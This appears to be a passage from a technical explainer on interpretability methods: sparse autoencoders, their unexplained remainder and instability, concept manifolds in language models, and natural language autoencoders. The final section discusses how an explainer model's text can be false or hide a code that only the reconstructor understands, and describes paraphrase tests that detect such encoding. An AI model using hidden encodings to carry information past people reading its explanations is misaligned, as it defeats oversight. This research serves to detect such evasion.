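A network's neurons may not be good units to describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its own dictionary of units from the network's activations. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, where superposition seems most likely. They can then subtract the SAE's reconstruction from the original activation and study what is left. They can also retrain the SAE from different starting weights to check whether it learns the same units.

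### From activation to labelled items

In the dictionary equation x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, training has to find both the directions dᵢ and a rule for computing the strengths fᵢ(x). It works like this:

1. An encoder subtracts b from the activation and computes a score for every item, each a weighted sum of the latent numbers plus a constant.
2. A simple nonlinear function sets most of the scores to zero. The few that survive form the sparse code.
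3. A decoder multiplies each surviving score by its item's direction and adds the results to b. The sum is the reconstruction, x̂.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, averaged over millions or billions of activations.

In the simplest version, the function is ReLU and the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer items active. Without pressure towards sparsity, an SAE with more items than the layer has dimensions could copy the activation. The directions all have length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

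The penalty also makes active items too weak. If an item's true strength is 4 and λ is 1, the loss (4 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 3.5. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by replacing the penalty with TopK, a function that keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Without precautions, up to 90% of their items went "dead", meaning they stopped activating during training, but only 7% did in their largest SAE, which had 16 million items and described activations from GPT-4.

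A language model labels each item in a separate step by describing the texts that activate it, much as it does for neurons. The loss does not depend on these labels, so a dictionary could reconstruct activations very well with items that nobody can name.

For a small example, take a layer with three dimensions, set b to zero, and suppose that the activation for a sports headline is (4, 3, 1). The dictionary has four items, and each score measures how far the activation extends along the item's direction:

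| Label | Direction | Score | After TopK with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Victory | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| France | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.6 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (4, 3, 0), so the unexplained remainder is (0, 0, 1). The activation's squared length is 26 and the remainder's is 1, so "tennis, victory" accounts for 25/26 of it, or about 96%, but leaves out whatever the third number represents.

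Such percentages can be very misleading when one direction dominates the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. In this model, as in many others, a few tokens have enormous activations, and nearly all the variance lies along a single direction. The other directions represent almost everything the layer encodes but hold only about 0.11% of the variance. The SAEs failed to explain 33% of the variance in those directions, which lowered the overall percentage by less than 0.04 points.

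### What the remainder contains

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of SAEs of many sizes and found that it needed a constant term, an error that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. According to their formula for GPT-4, an SAE with 32 active items per token would leave about 20% of the variance unexplained however large its dictionary, and one with 512 active items would leave about 16%. These figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that the remainder contains something other than features the dictionary had no room for.

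In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remainder directly in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using other researchers' Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction hardly distorts these dictionaries' scores, so the problem they reported with Qwen probably doesn't apply here.

Engels and colleagues first asked how much of the remainder a linear map could predict from the activation. In the example above, the remainder is the activation's third number, so a map that copies this number and discards the others predicts it perfectly. A dictionary that lacks a direction leaves this kind of remainder. But if the SAE may use only one item per activation, it represents (4, 3, 1) with "tennis", leaving a remainder of (0, 3, 1), and represents (2, 3, 1) with "victory", leaving (2, 0, 1). The second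 number of the remainder is now 3 or 0 depending on which item the SAE uses, and in general no fixed weighted sum of the activation's numbers can reproduce that.

They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the remainder, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The squared length of the remainder was more predictable, with 70–95% of its variance predicted. This also fits the idea that the SAE is missing features. If a feature is either absent or present at strength 2, omitting it adds 0 or 4 to the squared error, which is twice the feature's strength in both cases.

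As the dictionary grew, the part that the linear map couldn't predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers, as long as the number of active items was fixed. Larger dictionaries reduced only the predictable part. Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on the two parts separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its items were about five percentage points less interpretable. The nonlinear part therefore seems to contain fewer features that an SAE could still learn, although a gap of five points is modest evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

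Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't just noise with no effect on the model's output.

These results can be interpreted in several ways, but the linearly predictable part of the remainder probably consists largely of directions that the dictionary lacks. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this. It reports that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller remainder on such text than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs did, and that less of that remainder was linearly predictable.

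The nonlinear part is harder to explain. The encoder might be assigning poor strengths to good directions, as in the one-item example. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search for better strengths. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so the encoder is probably not the main cause. The nonlinear part may instead come from dense structure that no small set of items can capture, with random noise as the extreme case. The model may also represent some properties along curves, or through nonlinear combinations of simpler features. In that case, adding more directions won't help, because a direction is the wrong type of unit for those properties.

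Dictionaries for earlier parts of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part, so at least some of it can be traced to those earlier parts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, still regard the source of the constant error as unresolved. They also warn that published figures for this "dark matter" measure different quantities, so they aren't directly comparable.

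### What the remainder costs the model

To see how much the remainder matters, researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 2, 2.2 and 12 nats per token, the SAE has recovered 98% of the loss.

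However, a model predicts so badly with its residual stream zeroed that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. A better comparison is with a weaker model that works normally. Loss falls slowly as developers train with more compute. Suppose inserting the SAE raises a model's loss from 2 to 2.2, and it takes ten times as much training compute to lower the loss from 2.2 to 2. The model with the SAE inserted then predicts only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

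These numbers are invented, but the real ones are similar. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-item SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

A small rise in loss can hide a lot of damage because much of next-token prediction is easy. A model that has lost most of its specialised knowledge can still finish common phrases and get the grammar right. The 10% figure is also for an SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation through several layers requires an SAE at each, and the errors may accumulate.

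Still, 10% of the compute doesn't mean that the dictionary contains 10% of the features, since nobody knows how the number of features grows with compute. Converting loss to compute also requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for similar models, which researchers outside the large companies often lack. The result doesn't show which abilities have suffered, or whether the dictionary's items are useful for a particular task. Even perfect reconstruction wouldn't establish that they are useful, because the layer's original dimensions reconstruct every activation perfectly and may explain nothing.

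### Larger dictionaries are not just more detailed

Even a dictionary that left nothing unexplained might be only one of many equally good ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

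Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that items can split as a dictionary grows. One item for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If splitting were the only change, a larger dictionary would describe the same things in more detail.

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items, and "stitched" them together by inserting items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the inserted item carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the insertion duplicated it. They could usually predict the outcome from the cosine similarity between the inserted item and its nearest neighbour in the smaller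 dictionary, with 0.7 as a rough dividing line.

Of the 1,536 items in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close neighbour among the 768 items of the smallest. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the 768-item dictionary's average squared error rose from 2.7 to 3.3, while the 1,536-item dictionary's rose only from 2.2 to 2.5. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and the researchers found new items at each increase in dictionary size, up to 12,288 items.

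Some of the other items in larger dictionaries resembled several items from smaller dictionaries, which suggests that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A six-item dictionary could have one item for each colour and each shape, while a nine-item dictionary could instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square".

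The sparsity term favours items that combine features. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. Describing them separately takes two active items with a total strength of 2. A single item pointing halfway between them can represent the same blue square with a strength of 1.41. The combined item gets a smaller penalty whether training penalises the number of active items or their total strength, even if the network always treats colour and shape separately.

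If large dictionaries contain combinations, another SAE might separate them. Leask and colleagues trained "meta-SAEs", which treat the directions in an existing dictionary as the activations to explain. One meta-SAE described each of 49,152 directions with an average of 4 of its 2,304 meta-items. An item for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-items for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an item's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right item from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-items also resembled the items of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

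This is good evidence that many items aren't atomic, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. "Einstein" may be partly a combination of general concepts and partly something specific to Einstein. The experiments also covered only two language models, and all the dictionaries were much smaller than those for GPT-4.

### Same data, different items

Uniqueness is easier to test, by training the same SAE twice on the same data and changing only the random starting weights (the "seed"). Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, then paired the items of the two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity between partners. They called an item shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

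By this definition, two dictionaries of about 131,000 items for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their items. Dictionaries of about 33,000 items for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's items appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap.

The unshared items often had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a detection test. The item matched to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to something else. A clear label therefore doesn't show that another run would produce the same item.

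Some earlier evidence of agreement between SAEs is weaker than it seemed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may explain why other researchers could match features across layers so well. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the apparent stability of Archetypal SAEs, a design intended to be more stable, to shared starting weights. It proposes a different change to training that made dictionaries from separate seeds more similar.

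In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 items, on one layer of GPT-2 to look more closely at which items fail to recur. On average, an item had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This is considerably more than Paulo and Belrose's figures suggest, though the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes. About 52% of the items recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of items were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

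The unstable items mattered much less individually. The researchers switched off random groups of stable items and groups of unstable items four times as large, because unstable items fire less often. Removing the unstable items hardly affected the reconstruction and only slightly worsened the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable items and 11% of those for stable items, whose labels more often concerned phrases, grammar or broader meanings.

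Unstable items could still describe something real. On the clock face used earlier to illustrate superposition, one run might learn arrows pointing to 12, 4 and 8, and another might learn arrows pointing to 2, 6 and 10. At most two arrows from either set are needed to reach any point on the face. The nearest arrows in the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the usual threshold would count no matches between the runs even though both sets span the same plane.

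Gerasimov and colleagues created an artificial version of this situation with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane of a 32-dimensional space. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the directions of the unstable items also occupied a smaller region than those of the stable ones, and the region found in one run fitted the other runs well. But its effective number of dimensions was still about 60% of the layer's 768, so GPT-2 is a less clear-cut case than the artificial one. The researchers say they haven't shown that every unstable item arises in this way.

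### When the most important items are the least stable

Delisle and Tan's results seem to contradict the finding that unstable items matter little. They ranked the items in their GPT-2 dictionaries by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 items chosen at random.

The cause is again the dominant direction. A single item pointing along it could reconstruct it, but so could several items that each point partly along it and cancel out in all other directions. Nothing in TopK training favors the single item, so different runs produce different combinations. For example, the items (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), both at strength 50, add up to (60, 0). Removing the second leaves (30, 40), which is wrong in both dimensions. Much of the damage that makes the removed item look very important comes from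 breaking the cancellation.

Only about 1% of the features are of this kind, so both studies can be right. Most unstable features have little effect when removed, but a few have a very large one. Researchers often look for circuits by choosing the features that rank highest by this effect, so they may be choosing features that would not appear in another training run.

Delisle and Tan address this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 items that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The new SAEs also did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions, so some of the damage from using SAEs is avoidable. But even with this change, only 44–68% of all dictionary items recurred.

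Changing the sparsity term can make dictionaries much more stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, 0.3% of items were unstable with the L1 penalty, compared with 9.8% with TopK at a similar level of sparsity. However, the L1 dictionaries explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%. Pooling the most stable items from several runs gave more stable dictionaries with almost no loss of explained variance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds together with reconstruction loss.

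Stability doesn't prove that the items are the units the model computes with, though. If the penalty always favors the same one of several equally good descriptions, every run will produce the same dictionary. In the "blue square" example, every run might learn the nine combinations even if the model computes with six separate features.

### Useful without being unique

Many researchers respond that a dictionary doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Two different dictionaries can both describe the same activations accurately. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

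Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this defence more specific by arguing that SAEs are often a poor choice for acting on concepts people have already specified, but a good one for discovering concepts people didn't think to look for. Most of the disappointing results concern the first use. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers using SAE items did no better than classifiers using the original activations on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. This isn't surprising, because the reconstruction can't contain more information about the input than the activation it came from. Asking a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge also works better than strengthening an SAE item for it.

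The successes of SAEs involve questions whose answers nobody could list beforehand. To learn which properties of news headlines attract readers, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. Their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several other methods, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

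Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE to study how a language model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead, which they confirmed by intervening on its activations.

The unexplained remainder and the instability of features do less harm in this kind of work because researchers can check each discovery without the SAE. If they suspect that a certain topic attracts readers, they can label which headlines cover it and test whether those headlines attract more readers. An unreliable feature will fail this test. It even helps if a second training run produces different features, since they supply more hypotheses.

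Such checks can't show that a model lacks a concept. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could one day list all of a model's features and verify, for example, that it will never lie. That would require a complete dictionary, but a concept missing from one training run may appear in the next or remain in the part of the model's activations that no SAE has reconstructed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider tasks with known concepts, such as controlling a model's behaviour, more important than discovering unknown concepts.

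Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer in advance, even if the concept is familiar, like surprise in a headline. Their method requires a description in ordinary language before anyone can test the hypothesis. A feature that predicts engagement well would never become a hypothesis if neither a person nor a language model could say what its headlines have in common.

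## Concepts represented as curves and surfaces

An SAE feature covers a single direction, but some properties, such as rotation, don't fit on a line. If a model represents such a property as a circle or another curve, each latent dimension is only one coordinate of that shape and can look meaningless even when the whole shape is easy to understand.

### The days of the week on a circle

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day n at the point (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)):

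| Day | Angle | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first number is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday, so it does not always identify the day. The second differs for every day, but sorting the days by it, from highest to lowest, gives Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday, which is not the order of the week. The angle gives both the day and the order. It also makes calculation simple, because moving two days later always adds 102.9° to the angle, whereas the same move raises the second number by 0.97 from Monday and lowers it by 0.35 from Tuesday.

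In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They asked the models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, about as many as by guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it. To test whether Mistral used the circle, they moved the activation to another day's position on it and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Tests with points inside and outside the circle suggested that Mistral uses the angle to identify the day. Mistral also placed "very early on Tuesday" slightly towards Monday.

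The dimension with the most variance often represents something like intensity and isn't part of the circle. Intensity sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Someone who inspected only the strongest dimension would miss the circle of weekdays.

### When a feature needs more than one dimension

A one-dimensional feature is a single number, such as a strength along a direction. Two numbers don't necessarily make a two-dimensional feature, because they may be two separate features side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts a and b that meet either of these conditions:

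- The parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The inputs fall into two separate groups, and b is zero throughout one of them. This happens if a model has one number for each breed of dog and only one is ever active.

A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes meets either condition, as is the case for a full circle. However we rotate the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are never independent. A straight line also meets a circle at no more than two points, so b can't be zero for a whole group of inputs. Real activations are less regular than a perfect circle, so the researchers measure how close a feature comes to meeting each condition.

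The circle lies in a plane, and two linear probes can read its coordinates, so it is still compatible with the broader idea that activations are sums of simple parts.

### Finding the shapes in a language model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. They call these shapes manifolds, meaning curves or surfaces along which a property varies smoothly. They admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody knows whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

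To find the curve or surface that represents a concept, researchers wrote a template such as "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside", filled in many values, and recorded a language model's activation at the last token of each sentence. They then plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. Temperatures and ages formed lines, days formed a circle, years formed a helix, and colours formed a bowl-like surface with hue running around it.

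The researchers also moved the model's activation along these shapes by averaging the activations for each range of values, such as a band of temperatures, and stepping gradually from one average to the next. As they did this, the probabilities of "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" as the next word changed smoothly and in the expected order, so the model does use the shapes.

### Three ways to cover a curve with directions

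An SAE can reconstruct a curve accurately even though each of its items is a straight direction. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways it can do this, which the weekday circle can illustrate.

In shattering, each item covers its own small part of the curve. Seven items, one for each day of the week, would all have excellent labels, but the labels would not show that Sunday is next to Monday.

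Compact capture uses a few items that are active for every point and together span the space containing the curve. Two items are enough for the circle, one along each axis, if the SAE's constant b is (−1, −1) so that no strength is negative. Monday then has strengths 2 and 1, and Thursday has 0.10 and 1.43. This is the most economical description of the circle, but it is the least useful to someone who reads items individually, because neither item has a sensible label.

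In dilution, many items cover overlapping parts of the curve, several are active at each point, and no small group of them accounts for the whole curve.

When the researchers trained SAEs on sums of known shapes, the result depended on how many items could be active at once. A small limit led to shattering, a somewhat larger one to compact capture, and a large one to dilution. The SAEs they trained on Llama showed dilution, needing far more items to reconstruct a shape than it has dimensions. Among the items that represented calendar years, some responded to the final digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

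Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve in one language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". None of the 23 SAE items that reconstruct this curve has a label that refers to rhyme. Their labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'", the word "correlation", and descriptions of triangles.

Dilution could also explain part of the instability of SAE dictionaries, since different sets of directions can cover the same curve, like the two sets of arrows on the clock face. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that their individual directions matched poorly. For inputs from a particular manifold, however, the arrangement of the points was very similar across SAEs, so it may be reproducible even when the individual directions aren't.

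### Recovering the shape from its pieces

If a shape is spread over many items, researchers can try to group the items again. Comparing their directions isn't enough. In the shattered week, the items for Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.90. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which items are active together:

1. Record whether each item is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) for many tokens.
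2. Fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to these patterns: p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ). Here hᵢ accounts for how often item i is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two items tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for all the other items.
3. Group items that have strong links of either sign. Items for different days belong together precisely because they are almost never active at once.
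4. Check that each group's activations occupy only a few dimensions, then plot them.

The method recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a shape the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The researchers still call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution", because items that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

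The block-sparse featurizers in *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) change the dictionary itself by dividing its items into blocks of, say, three directions. For each input, the basic version keeps the k blocks with the largest combined strength, √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²), and sets the rest to zero. The strengths within a block can take any value, positive or negative, so one block can hold an entire circle. As in the scrambled encoder, the axes inside a block are arbitrary, so the unit to describe is the whole block.

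On artificial sums of known shapes, a single block explained 93–97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran their own version of this test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* and got 77% for blocks and 36% for an SAE. Grouping the SAE's items afterwards raised its score to 60–65%, but to only 41–59% when the shapes tended to occur together, while the blocks stayed at 77%. However, blocks had a milder form of the SAE's problem, as some shapes split across two blocks even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. In real vision models, most features split across several blocks.

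Fel and colleagues found that concepts in DINOv3, an image model, typically took up two to four dimensions. I treat this figure with some caution because Jerpelea and Ananthram saw up to three unrelated one-dimensional features share a block, and such a block would look multidimensional too. The number of dimensions a block uses therefore doesn't show that its contents are irreducible.

Block-sparse featurizers have added to what is known about the curve detectors in InceptionV1, one of the best-understood cases in interpretability. Each of these neurons responds to curves at a particular orientation. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that the neurons read from a single continuous shape that represents every orientation. Part of the block containing this shape repeats every 180°, which explains why some curve neurons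 respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. A neuron's label can therefore be clear and correct even when the neuron captures only part of a larger representation.

### One count, described in two ways

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is a list of tokens with no lengths attached.

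This character count can be described by ten items from a learned dictionary. Each is active over a range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and two or three are usually active at once. The count can also be described as a curve. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the 150 points formed a twisting line, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Reconstructing the activations from the ten items gave almost the same curve, with slight kinks. Replacing the position in those six dimensions with the position for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

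A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the model stores the count along one direction. If the representation were shaped like a spiral staircase, a probe would still predict the count well from the height, which rises steadily with every step, without detecting the turns.

The turns help the model notice when a line is nearly full. To do this, it has to compare the count with the line's width, which attention does by multiplying vectors. If each quantity were a single number, a count of 78 would give 78 × 80 = 6,240 for a width of 80 and 78 × 150 = 11,700 for a width of 150, so the line with more space left would have the larger product. For two points on a circle of radius one, the product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when the points are at the same angle. Gurnee and colleagues found parts of the attention mechanism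 that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the match is best when the count is slightly below the width. Extra dimensions also let the model keep 150 counts distinguishable without making some activations far longer than others.

The two descriptions agree about every count, apart from small reconstruction errors, so it makes little sense to ask which is correct, but they differ in how much a reader has to keep track of. Gurnee and colleagues say that describing the computation through separate items imposes a "complexity tax", which the curve reduces. They found the items first, though, and their early attempts to probe for the count directly went poorly, partly because they hadn't thought to distinguish the current count from the line's width.

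This gives us less reason to demand a single correct set of units, but some descriptions are still better than others. Any adequate description of the count has to preserve which counts are neighbours, and an unordered list of ten labels would lose that information.

### Steering along the curve

If a concept's shape matters, moving an activation along that shape should work better than moving it in a straight line. On the weekday circle, the straight-line midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where there are no days. The midpoint along the arc is (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday.

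Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted one curve through the average activation for each answer and another through the model's normal output probabilities. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another by each route, and measured how far the outputs strayed from normal along the way:

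| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and some of the probability went to words that aren't days.

The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the normal order. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days, though only 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is stronger evidence because the search targeted only the outputs, not the curve.

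The straight and curved routes start and end at the same activations, so the curved route's advantage lies in the values between them. It may not help someone who only wants to change "Monday" to "Thursday", but intermediate values matter for quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) shifted a model's estimate of the average of some numbers from 300 towards 700. On the straight route, the model's predictions were much too spread out when they centred on 500, while moving along the curve kept the spread about right. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that a curved method improved on straight steering most where the activations were more curved.

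### Shapes without names

Nearly all of these successes involve properties whose order people already knew. Wurgaft and colleagues needed that order to fit their curves, and they haven't tested abstract concepts such as flattery or refusal. The templates also make the task easier. If a set of sentences differs only in temperature, the main variation in the activations will probably relate to temperature, whereas ordinary text varies in many ways at once.

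Unsupervised searches have been less productive. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters of GPT-2's SAE items by how irreducible they seemed, and the clusters for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few other multidimensional features they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether their method missed them, or whether they failed to recognise what the high-ranking clusters meant.

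Even a clear shape can fit more than one concept. Seven clusters around a circle could represent the days of the week or the seven notes of a musical scale. The shape shows that there are seven values and which ones are neighbours, but someone still has to read the inputs to learn what the values are.

Naming the whole shape may not be enough either. Fel, Kowal and Byun found a block for pretzels in an image generator, and moving through it changes the pretzel's twists, braids and knots. "Pretzel" is a good label for the block, but it doesn't specify which pretzel each point represents.

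## Turning activations into text, and what the text does not carry

A paragraph can convey more about an activation than a one-word label can, and researchers can measure how much by trying to rebuild the activation from the paragraph alone. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that does this. In July, it published another method, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce.

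### Rebuilding an activation from a paragraph

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their method a natural language autoencoder (NLA), because the compressed version of the activation is ordinary text. It consists of two copies of the language model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted in place of one token. It writes a text of up to about 500 tokens.
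2. The reconstructor receives only that text. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from, plus a learned linear map that outputs a guess at the activation.

Both train to reduce the reconstruction error,

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is a text that the verbaliser writes for it, R(z) is the reconstructor's guess, and E averages over activations and texts. The researchers scale all activations to length one first, so the text only has to convey an activation's direction, not its length.

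The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, because its output is a string of separate words, which can't be adjusted smoothly. Reinforcement makes texts with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. For example, suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor turns "a tennis result" into (0.8, 0.6) and "a one-sided tennis result" into (0.64, 0.77). The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.0025, so training favours the second text.

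Training works badly if both parts start as copies of the model. The verbaliser has not been trained on activations in place of tokens, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start". They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would need to track at each point to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

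### Why the text need not be true

The reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether the text is true or readable. If the verbaliser wrote "a recipe for soup" for a tennis headline, and the reconstructor had learned to turn that phrase into the headline's activation, the error would be as small as with a correct description. The same could happen if the verbaliser wrote gibberish that the reconstructor had learned to decode. In some early runs without the warm start, the text gradually became garbled while the FVE rose.

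The warm start and a penalty on drifting away from it keep the text readable. To check for a hidden code, the researchers altered the texts before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on meaning rather than exact wording. The text can still be false, and these tests would not detect that, because a false statement also keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

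Independent researchers have tried something close to the soup example. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, and asked Claude to make the warm-start summaries false. They then had a newer Claude model judge the claims in the resulting texts:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after full training | Claims judged true after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
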